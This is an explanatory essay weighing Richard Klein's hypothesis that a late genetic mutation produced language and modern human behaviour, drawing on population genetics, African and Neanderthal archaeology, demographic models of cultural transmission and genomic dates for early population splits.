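# Did a late genetic change for language cause the jump in human capability?

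## The hypothesis and the genetics needed to judge it

According to the late-mutation hypothesis, one or a few genetic changes during the history of *Homo sapiens* produced language and, through language, modern behaviour. Archaeologists use "modern behaviour" to mean art, ornaments, varied tools, long-distance exchange and similar signs of symbolic culture. The best-known version is from Richard Klein, a Stanford archaeologist, who put it to general readers in Stanford Magazine's *Suddenly Smarter* (2002). People with modern-looking bodies and modern-sized brains lived in Africa and the Middle East at least 115,000 years ago, yet in Klein's reading they left no indisputable art until about 45,000 years ago. He argues that a chance mutation that reorganised the brain without enlarging it would explain the gap, and he thinks it may have given people spoken language.

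The linguist Noam Chomsky and the computer scientist Robert Berwick reached a similar view by studying grammar. According to *Language evolution and complexity considerations* (Martins and Boeckx, 2019), which disputes their argument, they hold that the core of language is a single operation that joins two units into a set. Because nobody can have half of such an operation, they conclude that one mutation must have produced it.

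The question matters beyond anthropology because people who expect sudden leaps in AI ability cite human evolution as a precedent. They reason that if a small change to an ape's brain was enough to produce civilisation, a small change to an AI system's design might also cause a jump in its ability.

### Three claims in one

The hypothesis claims that the change was late, that it was genetic, and that it consisted of one or a few mutations. Any one of these claims could be true while the others are false. All three must be true for the hypothesis to be true, so it can be no more probable than the least probable of them.

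Klein dates the proposed genetic change to between 50,000 and 40,000 years ago. Berwick and Chomsky give a wider range, between the first anatomically modern humans and a departure from Africa roughly 100,000 years ago. Proof that Neanderthals had language would rule out both date ranges, but a single mutation could still have occurred earlier, in an ancestor that Neanderthals and living people share.

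By Klein's own count in Stanford Magazine, most of the dozen or so specialists on the "leap" favour cultural, social or demographic explanations over his genetic one. One such explanation is that the population grew slowly until it crossed a threshold. On these accounts, people had the capacity all along and circumstances brought it out. Klein answers that nobody has explained why the population would have crossed a threshold just then, when drought seems to have shrunk most African populations.

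*Culture, genes, and the human revolution* raises the possibility that even a genetic change from the right period may have been an effect of new behaviour rather than its cause. Milk digestion is the standard example. Many adults in Europe and parts of Africa can digest milk because a variant that keeps the gene *LCT* active spread among their ancestors. It spread after those ancestors had begun to keep dairy animals.

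Language could have evolved late through hundreds of genetic variants, each with a slight effect, rather than through a single mutation. Martins and Boeckx know of no novel behaviour that arose from a single mutation. That is weaker evidence than it sounds, since geneticists have traced few behaviours of any kind to the mutations behind them.

### The timeline

The human and chimpanzee lineages split about 6 million years ago. *Complete sequencing of ape genomes* (Yoo, Rhie and colleagues, 2025) puts the split at 5.5 to 6.3 million years ago.

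The ancestors of archaic humans, meaning Neanderthals and Denisovans (a group that geneticists recognised from a finger bone in a Siberian cave), separated from those of living people roughly 600,000 years ago. Geneticists get such dates by counting the differences between genomes and dividing by the rate at which mutations accumulate, which is uncertain. *The complete genome sequence of a Neanderthal from the Altai Mountains* (Prüfer, Racimo and colleagues, 2013) gives 553,000 to 589,000 years by one method and 550,000 to 765,000 by another, and describes its split times as approximate at best. With the faster mutation rate that earlier work had drawn from fossils, the same data give 275,000 to 383,000 years.

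*Estimating divergence times from DNA sequences* dates the split between Neanderthals and modern humans to between 510,000 and 707,000 years ago. Reich (2026), in the preprint *Hypothesis*, uses a range of 694,000 to 825,000 years ago. Gómez-Robles (2019), in *Dental evolutionary rates and its implications for the Neanderthal–modern human divergence*, argued from the speed at which teeth evolve that the split came before 800,000 years ago. The choice among these dates matters little to the dispute about Klein's mutation, since even the most recent is more than five times as old as the date he gives for it.

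More importantly, the Neanderthal and modern human lineages interbred after they split. In 2002 Klein could still say that living people carry no Neanderthal genes. Prüfer and colleagues later estimated that 1.5 to 2.1 per cent of the DNA of people outside Africa comes from Neanderthals. *A high-coverage Neandertal genome from the Altai Mountains* (Massilani, Peyrégne and colleagues, 2026) reports that Neanderthals also received DNA from a group related to early modern humans about 200,000 years ago. A variant that Neanderthals and living people share is therefore usually, but not always, older than the split.

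*Homo sapiens* is about 300,000 years old. *Lithic Miniaturization Provides a Signature of an MIS4‐3 Southern Dispersal*, a review of stone-tool evidence, gives this figure, and the earliest fossils that anthropologists commonly assign to the species are about that age. The species probably began with a merger of two populations. In *A structured coalescent model reveals deep ancestral structure*, Cousins, Scally and Durbin (2025) infer that these populations separated about 1.5 million years ago and came together about 300,000 years ago, in a ratio of about 80 to 20.

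The main spread out of Africa happened about 60,000 to 50,000 years ago. *Major expansion in the human niche preceded out of Africa dispersal* (Hallett, Leonardi and colleagues, 2025) traces most of the ancestry of living Eurasians to a small population that left about 50,000 years ago, with little or no contribution from earlier emigrants. All non-Africans sequenced so far share one episode of interbreeding with Neanderthals, which *Earliest modern human genomes constrain timing of Neanderthal admixture* dates to 45,000 to 49,000 years ago. Some researchers dispute so recent an exit. *Genomic evidence supports the “long chronology” for the peopling of Sahul* (Sahul is the ice-age landmass of Australia and New Guinea) dates the emergence of non-African lineages to 63,000 to 72,000 years ago.

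### How a variant arises and spreads

A mutation is a change that occurs when DNA is copied. *Estimating divergence times from DNA sequences* assumes a rate of 1.25 × 10⁻⁸ mutations per letter per generation, which gives a child about 75 new mutations across about 6 billion letters. The new form of a site is called the derived variant, and the older form is called the ancestral variant. Geneticists tell them apart by looking at other primates. Massilani and colleagues, for instance, counted a letter as ancestral if chimpanzees, gorillas and other primates carry it.

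Most new variants vanish within a few generations, because the one carrier has no children or happens to pass on the other copy. A useless variant can also become more common by chance. These random changes in frequency are called drift, and fixation is the state in which every member of a population carries the same variant. Under drift alone, a variant's chance of eventual fixation equals its present frequency. Reich relies on this rule, under which a variant at 5 per cent has a 5 per cent chance of fixation, and two independent variants at 5 per cent have a 0.25 per cent chance of both reaching it. A new mutation among 10,000 people is one copy in 20,000, so its chance is 1 in 20,000. Mutations are so numerous that some useless ones reach fixation anyway, so fixation doesn't prove that a variant did anything.

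Selection can raise a variant's chance of fixation. The selection coefficient, *s*, is the variant's reproductive advantage. With *s* = 0.01, carriers of one copy leave 1 per cent more offspring on average, and carriers of two copies leave 2 per cent more in the simplest model. A new variant's chance of fixation is then about 2*s*, or 2 per cent. That is 400 times its chance under drift alone in the population of 10,000, but about 98 in 100 such mutations still disappear.

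How fast a variant spreads also depends on *s*. By standard theory, a variant with *s* = 0.01 in a well-mixed population of 10,000 takes about 1,300 generations to go from one copy to fixation, or nearly 40,000 years at 30 years a generation. With *s* = 0.1, fixation takes under 200 generations, or a little over 5,000 years. Klein dates the mutation to about 45,000 years ago and holds that everyone on earth was fully modern by 30,000 years ago. To reach fixation in those 15,000 years, a variant needs an advantage of about 3 per cent, or more if people lived in scattered groups that seldom met, as they surely did. An advantage of that size is large by the usual standards of evolution, but not absurd for something as useful as language.

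Stanford Magazine's account adds that the mutation would have arisen in a small population, because large ones "swamp" even helpful variants. Population genetics gives this little support. The 2*s* rule hardly depends on population size unless the population is tiny or the advantage is very small, and a small population produces fewer mutations. At the rate above, a particular change to a particular DNA letter would occur about once every 360,000 years in a population of 10,000. A single-mutation explanation is therefore much more plausible if many different mutations could have had the same effect.

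### The trace of a sweep

Selection for a genetic variant leaves a mark in the DNA around it. Parents pass on chromosomes in long stretches, so a favoured variant spreads together with whatever DNA happened to lie near it on the chromosome where it arose. Recombination, the shuffling between a parent's two copies of each chromosome, gradually separates the variant from that DNA. If the variant becomes common quickly, there is little time for shuffling, and most people end up with the same long stretch. Geneticists call the variant's rise a selective sweep and the spread of the neighbouring DNA hitchhiking.

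The width of the stretch depends on the ratio between the recombination rate and the selection coefficient. *The classical hitchhiking model with continuous mutational pressure and purifying selection* credits this result to Maynard Smith and Haigh. In humans, a selection coefficient of 0.01 removes the variation from very roughly 100,000 letters, and a coefficient of 0.1 removes it from close to a million.

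*Genome-wide scans for selective sweeps using convolutional neural networks* lists three classic signs of a selective sweep: lower diversity around the selected site, a surplus of very rare and very common derived variants, and tight correlations among variants on the same side of the site but not across it. Tajima's D, a statistic that turns negative when a stretch of DNA has an excess of rare variants, detects part of this pattern.

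None of these signs is conclusive. Rapid population growth also produces an excess of rare variants. Selection against harmful mutations lowers diversity nearby too, and *Pervasive Hitchhiking at Coding and Regulatory Sites in Humans* leaves open whether that process or repeated sweeps explains the low diversity close to functional DNA. Selection may favour an old variant that already sits among different neighbouring variants on many chromosomes, which leaves only a faint trace. *Selection plays the hand it was dealt* argues that human adaptation commonly works this way. New mutations and recombination erase the signs over a couple of hundred thousand years, so a strong sweep 50,000 years ago ought to be visible today, while one from before the Neanderthal split mostly would not be.

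To find selective sweeps, Prüfer and colleagues also searched for stretches where Neanderthal and Denisovan DNA falls outside the range of variation in living people. They ranked these stretches by length, because when a variant spreads quickly, recombination has less time to break up the DNA around it. They found 63 candidate regions containing 2,123 single-letter changes that are fixed or nearly fixed in living people. That is about 34 per region, so a sweep can narrow the search to a region but seldom to the change responsible.

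### Proteins and regulatory regions

Some DNA codes for proteins, and a mutation there can change one of a protein's building blocks, the amino acids, in every tissue that makes the protein. Regulatory regions control when and where genes are active but don't code for proteins. A mutation in one of them can affect only a single organ or phase of growth. For example, adults who can digest milk make the same enzyme as infants, and a regulatory variant keeps them producing it after infancy.

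Prüfer and colleagues catalogued the sites where living people differ from archaic humans and apes. Across 1,094 present-day genomes, they found 31,389 single-letter changes that everyone shared. Only 96 of these alter an amino acid, in 87 proteins, while about 3,000 may affect gene activity. If the mutation Klein proposes altered a protein and reached fixation, it should be among those 96, which are few enough to test experimentally. If it was regulatory, there are about thirty times as many candidates, and their effects are much harder to predict from the sequence.

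The catalogue of fixed differences is based on only one high-quality Neanderthal genome and one Denisovan genome, so further genomes can only shorten it. The mutation behind a fixed difference may also be older than the split, because the common ancestors could have carried both forms and each lineage later lost a different one.

### Speech, language and general cognition

Speech is the production and perception of rapid strings of sounds. Language is the system of words and rules for combining them that speech expresses, though signers have full language without speaking. General cognition covers reasoning, memory and planning, including on tasks that involve no words. Psychologists can score these abilities separately. In *Ancient regulatory evolution shapes individual language abilities in present-day humans*, Casten, Koomar and colleagues (2026) extracted seven factors from 17 assessments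 of 350 children between kindergarten and fourth grade. One factor reflects nonverbal IQ, while others track abilities such as sentence repetition and listening comprehension. These factors describe how scores cluster in children today, and cannot by themselves show that the abilities evolved separately.

The proposals concern different abilities. Klein proposes a mutation that increased the capacity to innovate and think in symbols, possibly through spoken language. Berwick and Chomsky focus on syntax and treat the rest of language as peripheral. Damage to one copy of the gene *FOXP2* disrupts both speech and language. *TKTL1*, one of the 87 proteins in the catalogue, is active in the layers of the fetal brain where neurons form, so if it is a candidate for anything, it is general cognition. Results for one ability do not carry over to the others. A change in the calls of engineered mice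 may bear on speech, and extra neurons in a growing cortex may bear on general cognition, but neither experiment tests syntax.

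## Klein's neural mutation of 50,000 years ago

Klein's argument rests largely on what people ate and what they left behind. *The Dawn of Human Culture* (Klein and Edgar, 2002) describes Klasies River Mouth, a group of caves on the southern coast of South Africa where people lived, with short interruptions, from about 120,000 to 60,000 years ago. Their bones look essentially modern. They made fire at will, gathered shellfish and drove whole herds of eland, a large but docile antelope. They mostly avoided buffalo, which were more common and more dangerous. They left few bones of flying birds and almost no fish bones, although the sea was close and cormorants carried fish into the same caves.

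By about 20,000 years ago, people at nearby Nelson Bay Cave were killing many more buffalo and wild pigs. They also fished, and they timed their visits to the coast for the season when they could pick young seals off the beach. Klein and Edgar credit new equipment, such as bows and arrows, fishing gear and ostrich eggshells used as water bottles. The comparison shows that people became better hunter-gatherers, but only roughly when, because some 40,000 years separate the two sets of remains and drought seems to have nearly emptied southern Africa for much of that time.

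Klein relies on evidence from East Africa for the date. At Enkapune Ya Muto, a rock shelter in Kenya, the archaeologist Stanley Ambrose found nearly 600 fragments of ostrich eggshell, about 40,000 years old. Someone had shaped 13 of them into disc-shaped beads about 6 millimetres wide, and many others had broken during shaping. The !Kung hunter-gatherers of Botswana give such beads as gifts to create ties between distant groups, who can then turn to each other in a drought. Klein and Edgar admit that nobody knows whether the ancient beads had this use, but they take the hours of work spent making them as a sign of symbolic thought.

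Klein (1995), in *Anatomy, Behavior, and Modern Human Origins*, had already listed ten novelties that he dated to between 50,000 and 40,000 years ago. They include undisputed art, elaborate graves, fishing, standard tool types in bone and ivory, stone carried over scores or hundreds of kilometres, and settlement of the coldest parts of Eurasia. He accepted that earlier people flaked stone well, collected minerals they could have used as pigment, and sometimes buried their dead. But he thought their tools came in few types and hardly varied from place to place or over tens of thousands of years.

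### From the record to the brain

Klein argues that until about 50,000 years ago, bodies and behaviour changed slowly and more or less together. After that, bodies hardly changed, while behaviour changed faster and faster. Klein and Edgar treat this as the latest of three or four jumps. Flaked stone tools appeared about 2.5 million years ago, at roughly the time brains grew larger than those of apes. Hand axes followed about 1.7 million years ago, along with human body proportions. Better hand axes and a spurt in brain size came about 600,000 years ago, though they call this episode weakly documented. They reason that if new behaviour came with biological change before, it probably did so again. Because brain size did not grow this time, they place the change in the brain's wiring. They suggest that rapid speech brought the ability to work through "what if" questions in the mind.

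The reviewer for American Scientist (2002) disputed the precedent for this argument. Human brains grew to three times the size of ape brains while toolkits stayed crude and nearly unchanged for hundreds of thousands of years at a stretch, and the cultural explosion followed a small decrease in average brain size. If brains often improved without tools changing, a sudden change in tools is weak evidence of when the brain changed.

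Klein and Edgar also try to rule out the competing explanations. Randall White, an archaeologist who studies Ice Age ornaments, thinks that denser populations or larger gatherings produced new forms of social organisation, which required ornaments. Ofer Bar-Yosef, who studies the origins of farming, suggests that new ways of getting food increased the population and sent groups out in search of land, as farming did much later. Klein and Edgar reply that neither the number of sites in East Africa nor the density of debris in them rises before the change. They don't think a climatic shock explains the change either. The eruption of Mount Toba in Sumatra about 73,500 years ago was the largest in 2 million years, but no burst of invention followed it.

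A mutation needs no such trigger, because it arises by chance. But chance would explain a change 90,000 or 20,000 years ago equally well, so the date does not favour a mutation over its rivals. Klein and Edgar call the social explanations "at least as circular" as their own, since the only evidence for the proposed social change is the new behaviour it is meant to explain. The same is true of the mutation. They concede that the choice is "more a matter of taste or philosophy than it is of evidence".

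Klein and Edgar write that their idea "cannot be tested or falsified by experiment or by examination of relevant human fossils". A skull shows the size of a brain but very little of its wiring. Neanderthal skulls have a different shape from ours, but Klein does not think anyone can say whether the difference affected how the brain worked. He and Edgar see nothing in the skulls to show that Neanderthals lacked language.

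Genetic evidence offered another way to test the idea. In 2001 geneticists at Oxford reported the effects of damage to *FOXP2*, and Klein and Edgar took them to mean that a single mutation could lie behind modern speech. The American Scientist reviewer objected that a broken plug will stop a television from working, but the plug does not produce the picture. In 2002 a team in Germany compared the gene across species and, according to Stanford Magazine's *New Evidence Supports Klein* (2002), dated the human version to around 100,000 years ago. Klein welcomed the result, saying it established that genes could have changed human thinking after the brain reached full size. He predicted that the last important changes would date from roughly 50,000 years ago.

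That reading was generous. A date of 100,000 years ago is twice as old as the one Klein needed, and it falls in the middle of the occupation of Klasies River Mouth, when by his own account people did not yet behave in a modern way. At most, the result showed that a genetic change relevant to language could have happened late.

### Africa before 50,000 years ago

Many archaeologists of Africa reject the premise that there was a sudden change to explain. McBrearty and Brooks (2000), in *The revolution that wasn't*, argue that the "revolution" comes from a Eurocentric reading of the evidence. In Europe the new behaviour does arrive abruptly, because modern humans brought it with them when they replaced the Neanderthals. In Africa, McBrearty and Brooks find many of the same traits tens of thousands of years earlier, in the Middle Stone Age, a period that began 250,000 to 300,000 years ago. Their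 list has eight items:

- blades and microliths (very small stone tools)
- bone tools
- a wider geographic range
- specialised hunting
- the use of aquatic resources
- long-distance trade
- systematic processing of pigment
- art and decoration

These traits appear at sites far apart in space and time. McBrearty and Brooks conclude that Africans assembled modern behaviour gradually and later carried it to other continents. Longa Martínez (2010), in *A critical note on Mcbrearty and Brooks*, separates the claim that modern behaviour emerged gradually from the claim that it emerged in Africa. Klein has always accepted the African origin, so only the gradual emergence counts against his hypothesis.

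Some items on the list count against Klein more than others, and the stone tools are among the weaker ones. The archaeologist John Shea, who makes stone tools himself, examined some from a 195,000-year-old site in Ethiopia and saw nothing primitive about them, according to The Wilson Quarterly's *The Revolution That Wasn't*. But Klein grants that people of that period were skilled at flaking stone. Regional variety is a bigger problem for him. Middle Stone Age people fixed stone points to shafts, and the shapes of these points differ from one part of Africa to another, which is hard to reconcile with his view that toolkits were uniform.

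The find that worried Klein most in 1995 came from Katanda, in what is now the Democratic Republic of the Congo, where excavators had recovered carefully shaped barbed bone points and evidence of fishing. Measurements of radiation damage in hippopotamus teeth, and of the energy stored in the sand above them, suggested an age of between 155,000 and 90,000 years. Klein had co-authored one of the papers on the site's dating. He wrote that if the dates were right, modern behaviour and modern anatomy might have appeared together, and somebody would have to explain why people at other African sites of the same age did not fish or make such tools.

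By 2002 Klein was questioning the age of the Katanda points. He told Stanford Magazine that they show less wear than the animal bones found with them, so they may have slipped down from a younger layer. In Discover's *The slow crawl forward*, Brooks defends the site by pointing out that four dating techniques all gave old ages. But those techniques dated the teeth and the sand, not the points, so they do not fully answer Klein's objection. Another sceptic quoted in the article remarked that the fishermen must have had "a hell of a lot of dull people" around them. Katanda remains an isolated case and a weak basis for rejecting Klein's date.

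Shell beads from Blombos Cave, on the South African coast, are much harder to explain away. The cave first drew attention for pieces of ochre, a soft red iron-rich mineral, engraved with cross-hatching about 77,000 years ago. Klein allowed that this might be art, but he would not let "a few isolated 'masterpieces'" outweigh the rest of the record and suggested that they might be the work of "an occasional premodern Leonardo". *Middle Stone Age shell beads from South Africa* (Henshilwood, d'Errico and colleagues, 2004) then reported 41 pierced snail shells of about the same age from the cave, with wear of the kind that a string would cause. Later work there found more engraved ochre, some about 100,000 years old.

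Morocco has older examples. *Early Middle Stone Age personal ornaments from Bizmoune Cave* (Sehasseh, Fernandez and colleagues, 2021) describes 33 shell beads, many from deposits at least 142,000 years old. People at Taforalt, also in Morocco, pierced shells of the same species about 82,000 years ago.

Klein had said in advance what evidence would persuade him. In 1995 he asked for fairly large numbers of patterned objects from well-documented contexts. In a 2000 paper, excerpted in MIT OpenCourseWare's *The pace of elaboration of early human culture* (2006), he added that the layers must be deep and sealed. The beads come close to meeting this standard. Blombos yielded three times as many finished beads as Enkapune Ya Muto, the site Klein offers as the dawn of modern behaviour. One gifted individual also cannot explain why people at opposite ends of Africa strung small shells tens of thousands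 of years apart.

His remaining objection is that the early traditions did not last. Beads largely drop out of the known African record after about 70,000 years ago and become common again only around 50,000 to 40,000 years ago. The fine stone points and small blades of southern Africa also disappeared after relatively short periods. This pattern needs an explanation, but a mutation 50,000 years ago does not provide one, because it does not account for the earlier beads. Klein's defenders would have to argue that people could make and wear ornaments for tens of thousands of years without modern minds, but then the 13 beads from Kenya would not be evidence of modern minds either.

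Klein himself raised a separate problem, the settlement of Australia. Even when sea levels were low, the first settlers had to cross 80 to 100 kilometres of open water, and he thought it would be hard to argue that people who built boats for such a voyage lacked modern minds. When he wrote, two sites in northern Australia had just produced dates of up to 60,000 years. Clarkson, Jacobs and colleagues later re-excavated one of them and reported an even older age in *Human occupation of northern Australia by 65,000 years ago* (2017). Other researchers dispute that age, partly because artefacts can sink through sand and partly because it is hard to reconcile with the genetic dates for the spread out of Africa. If the older dates are right, people with the abilities Klein had in mind left Africa before the date he proposed for the mutation.

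### Which traits should count

Klein and McBrearty disagree about dates, but both work from lists of traits. Henshilwood and Marean (2003), in *The Origin of Modern Human Behavior*, object to the lists themselves. Archaeologists drew them up largely from the European Upper Palaeolithic, the period that began when modern humans arrived in Europe, so the lists favour populations that lived as Ice Age Europeans did. Many of the traits also depend on circumstances, since people tend to take up fishing, trapping birds or hunting dangerous animals when easier food runs short. The people of Klasies River Mouth may have left buffalo alone because they had enough eland.

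Henshilwood and Marean would ask instead whether people used objects as symbols to organise their social lives. Beads are good evidence of this, because an ornament has little point unless other people understand it. This standard is a more direct test of what minds could do, but a site where no symbols are found may still have belonged to people who had plenty of them, because song, stories, body paint and carved wood seldom survive. Klein similarly explains Africa's lack of painted caves to rival Lascaux by a shortage of deep caves that would have preserved such paintings, not by an inability to paint.

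### Neanderthals and symbols

If Neanderthals used symbols, a mutation confined to *Homo sapiens* 50,000 years ago cannot have made symbols possible. Klein took this problem seriously from the start. Possible evidence of Neanderthal symbol use comes from the Châtelperronian, a toolmaking tradition of France and northern Spain that he dated to between 42,000 and 36,000 years ago. At one of its sites, the Grotte du Renne, excavators found shaped bone tools, pendants and what appear to be hut floors, along with teeth that look Neanderthal. At Saint-Césaire, a partial Neanderthal skeleton lay among Châtelperronian tools.

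Klein was tempted to conclude that Neanderthals had copied their new neighbours. But he recognised that if they could copy modern behaviour, they were not biologically incapable of it, and he could not explain why they had not copied it more widely. He called the Châtelperronian "a major puzzle". Radiocarbon dates published by Higham, Jacobi and colleagues in 2010 suggested that material from different layers at the Grotte du Renne might have become mixed. Welker, Hajdinjak and colleagues (2016) then used proteins to identify bone fragments from the Châtelperronian layers as archaic human. This strengthens the case that Neanderthals lived there, but it does not prove that they made the pendants.

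Older finds avoid the question of whether Neanderthals copied modern humans. *Evidence for Neandertal Jewelry* (Radovčić et al., 2015) describes eight eagle talons from Krapina in Croatia, about 130,000 years old, with cut marks and polished patches that suggest somebody wore them. Hoffmann, Standish and colleagues (2018) used the decay of uranium into thorium to date mineral crusts on top of red paint in three Spanish caves. They concluded that some of the paint was at least 64,000 years old, which is about 20,000 years before modern humans are known to have reached the region. Critics point out that water can wash uranium out of a crust and make it look too old, and they question whether some of the red marks are paintings.

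The talons seem to me the better evidence, since their age does not depend on dating a thin crust. They are, however, much less sophisticated than the art in Chauvet Cave. Neither find proves that Neanderthals had language. If Neanderthals used symbols, they may have inherited the ability from the ancestor they share with us, developed it separately, or acquired it through interbreeding about 200,000 years ago. In each case, the ability existed well before Klein's mutation.

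### More people, more skills

Skills that appear, vanish and come back are what one would expect if the size of the population determined which skills survived. Joseph Henrich (2004), in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, gave this idea a mathematical form. Suppose that everyone in a new generation tries to copy the most skilled person in the previous one. Most of them fall short. Call the typical shortfall α, which is larger for harder skills. Learners also differ from one another, by an amount that depends on β, and occasionally one of them does better than the person they copied. The more learners there are, the more likely it is that somebody will. In a group of *N* learners, the average level of skill changes in each generation by

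Δz = −α + β(0.577 + ln *N*)

Skill therefore improves only when *N* is larger than e^(α/β − 0.577). The threshold is about 83 learners if α is five times β, and about 616 if α is seven times β. A group that shrinks below the threshold for a difficult skill will gradually lose that skill, even though nobody's brain has changed. Henrich proposed this to explain why Tasmanians ended up with a simpler toolkit than their ancestors after rising seas cut them off from mainland Australia.

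Powell, Shennan and Thomas (2009), in *Late Pleistocene Demography and the Appearance of Modern Human Behavior*, extended the model to many groups scattered across a landscape. In their simulations, people learned from a parent and could then improve by copying someone more skilled, and some moved between groups. Denser settlement and more movement both raised the level of skill a population could maintain, because a good technique could spread before the group that held it died out. Powell and colleagues then used the DNA of living people to estimate that sub-Saharan Africa had reached the population density of early Upper Palaeolithic Europe by about the time modern behaviour first appeared in Africa. On this account, people had the ability all along, and a fall in numbers or in contact between groups could explain why the early African traditions ended.

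The model explains the intermittent record better than a mutation does, but the evidence for the population sizes is thin. DNA from living people gives only a rough idea of how many people were having children in a region 100,000 years ago, and a still rougher idea of how often they met. *Archaeological shellfish size and later human evolution in Africa* (Klein and Steele, 2013) uses a more direct measure, the size of shells in ancient rubbish heaps. Heavy collecting removes the large shellfish first, so small shells suggest many collectors. Along the South African coast, shells from the Middle Stone Age are consistently larger than those from the Later Stone Age that followed. Klein and Steele conclude that populations stayed small while people were making the early beads and engravings, and grew sharply only near the end of the Middle Stone Age. This counts against population growth as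 the cause of the early finds, but arguably supports it as the cause of the later, lasting change.

Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016), in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, doubt the model's assumption that learners always seek out the best expert. They also point out that among recent hunter-gatherers, larger populations do not reliably have more complex toolkits. Kline and Boyd (2010) did find that larger populations had more complex fishing gear in ten island societies in Oceania. Neither result is decisive, because ten societies are a small sample and hunter-gatherers who trade with their neighbours may belong to a larger pool of learners than their own group.

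### What archaeology can settle

A well-dated find can show that people had an ability by a certain time, but not when they acquired it. The American Scientist reviewer accused Klein and Edgar of the "Fallacy of Instant Consequences", the assumption that language must have transformed behaviour as soon as it appeared. Creative people are rare, he argued, so a small population could have had language for tens of thousands of years before leaving much sign of it. The anthropologist Ian Tattersall similarly argues, in *An Evolutionary Framework for the Acquisition of Symbolic Cognition by Homo sapiens*, that a neural innovation arose at the origin of our species and symbolic behaviour followed much later, once people had discovered what their brains could do. His account keeps Klein's sudden biological change but not the date of 50,000 years ago. It fits the early beads, but it is very hard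 to refute because it links brain and behaviour so loosely.

A sudden change in the archaeological record does not prove a genetic cause. Farming transformed human life within a few thousand years, beginning about 11,000 years ago, and Klein does not attribute it to a mutation. He argues that farming drew on an ability people already had, whereas the change 50,000 years ago created that ability. Whether the ability existed before then is in dispute, and the speed of the change cannot settle it.

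Klein said that finding numerous modern artefacts in Africa that are indisputably much older than 45,000 years would refute his hypothesis. The beads from Blombos and Morocco go a long way towards meeting that condition, and they make his date the weakest part of the hypothesis. They have much less bearing on whether the cause was genetic. A 142,000-year-old bead shows that its maker could pierce a shell and had some reason to wear it, but not whether that ability came from one mutation, hundreds of mutations, or something earlier generations had worked out.

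## What the separation of living populations says about the date of language

Artefacts show what people did by a certain date, so some researchers use the family tree of living populations to work out what people were born able to do. Every living population has language in the full sense, though some separated very early, above all the ancestors of the Khoe-San, the indigenous hunter-gatherers and herders of southern Africa. If people inherit the capacity for language, and both sides of that separation have it, their shared ancestors probably had it already. The linguist Riny Huybregts made this argument in 2017, and Miyagawa, DeSalle and colleagues (2025) have since based it on more genetic studies in *Linguistic capacity was present in the Homo sapiens population*. Miyagawa and colleagues argue that if the capacity had arisen later on one side, some people today would have no language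 or would communicate in a fundamentally different way.

The premise that all living people share the same capacity for language is well supported. The world's 7,000 or so languages are built along similar lines, and a child adopted as a baby learns the language of its new home whatever its ancestry. In *Insights into human genetic variation and population history from 929 diverse genomes*, Bergström, McCarthy and colleagues (2020) also found no genetic variant that everyone in one major region carries and nobody elsewhere does.

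The argument gives only a latest possible date for language. Dediu and Levinson (2013) could accept every step of it and still think, as they do in *On the antiquity of language*, that something like modern language existed half a million years ago, before the Neanderthal split.

### How geneticists date a separation

Dividing the differences between two genomes by the mutation rate gives the age of the ancestors from whom both inherited their DNA, which is much greater than the age of the separation. If we trace one stretch of DNA back from a person in each population, the two lines of descent cannot meet until both reach the ancestral population, and they may continue for a very long time there before they reach a common ancestor. *Estimating divergence times from DNA sequences* infers an ancestral population of about 17,000, and at that size the wait for a common ancestor averages about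 a million years. Geneticists have to subtract this wait, which is several times longer than the time since the separation, so a small mistake about the size or structure of the ancestral population causes a large mistake in the date.

The method in that paper uses two copies of the genome from each of two populations and counts, at each site, how many copies in each population carry the derived variant. Variants found in both populations are mostly older than the separation, and their number indicates how large the ancestral population was. Variants found in only one population keep accumulating after the separation, so they give its date. The calculation assumes that the ancestral population stayed the same size and mated at random, and that nobody migrated between the two populations after they separated.

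Other programs estimate how often lines of descent from different populations meet in each period, and compare this with how often lines within one population meet. In the distant past the two rates are equal. After a clean separation, the rate between populations is zero. Researchers usually date the separation to when the ratio of the rate between populations to the rate within them is one half. If this ratio falls slowly toward the present, the populations probably went on exchanging people.

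In *A weakly structured stem for human origins in Africa* (2023), Ragsdale, Weaver and colleagues instead modelled whole population histories, with splits, mergers, migration and changes in size, and tested which best predicted the correlations between neighbouring variants in 290 genomes. Recombination breaks these correlations down over time, so they help to date past events.

### Dates for the oldest separation

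Estimates of when living populations separated cluster around 300,000 and around 130,000 years ago. The older dates come mainly from ancient DNA. In *Southern African ancient genomes estimate modern human divergence* (2017), Schlebusch, Malmström and colleagues sequenced seven people from KwaZulu-Natal in South Africa, including three hunter-gatherers who lived about 2,000 years ago. They found that 9 to 30 per cent of the ancestry of every living Khoe-San group comes from later mixing with East Africans or Eurasians, which makes the separation look more recent than it was. The ancient genomes avoid this problem and gave a date of 350,000 to 260,000 years ago. According to Popular Archaeology's *Modern humans emerged more than 300,000 years ago, new study suggests*, the oldest figure comes from comparing a boy from Ballito Bay with the Mandinka of West Africa.

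In December 2025 the same research group published a much larger set of genomes, from 28 people who lived in South Africa between 10,200 and 150 years ago (Jakobsson, Bernhardsson and colleagues, *Homo sapiens-specific evolution unveiled by ancient southern African genomes*). In estimates based on the most complete genomes, their ancestors separated from all other populations about 310,000 to 240,000 years ago.

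Ragsdale and colleagues sequenced 44 Nama, a Khoe-San people, and arrived at a much younger date. Their best models, which allow for later mixing, put the separation of Nama ancestors from other Africans at 120,000 to 135,000 years ago, and no model that fitted well put it before about 140,000. Methods based on meeting rates give some dates within this range and others well above or below it. Bergström and colleagues estimate 126,000 years for the San and the Yoruba of West Africa, and 162,000 for the San and people outside Africa. Mallick, Li and colleagues (2016), in *The Simons Genome Diversity Project*, estimate 87,000 and 131,000 years for the corresponding pairs. They caution that the true mutation rate could be 30 per cent higher or lower than the one they used, which would put the 131,000 figure between about 100,000 and 190,000.

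The disagreement is unresolved, but Ragsdale and colleagues think faulty assumptions explain it. If the ancestral population grew or consisted of several groups, lines of descent took longer to meet, so a method that assumes one population of constant size gives too old a separation date. Dates estimated from the rate at which lines meet can also be too recent. In one test on simulated data, two populations that had separated 60,000 years ago and then stayed in contact appeared to have separated 15,000 years ago. Defenders of the older dates can reply that a version of their method that depends less on ancestral population size gives nearly the same result.

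Miyagawa and colleagues deal with the disagreement by pooling 15 studies. For the nine that used whole genomes, the median upper limit is 162,000 years and the median lower limit is 108,000. They adopt the midpoint, 135,000 years. DNA from the Y chromosome, which passes from father to son, gives 138,000 years, and mitochondrial DNA, which passes from mother to child, gives 110,000.

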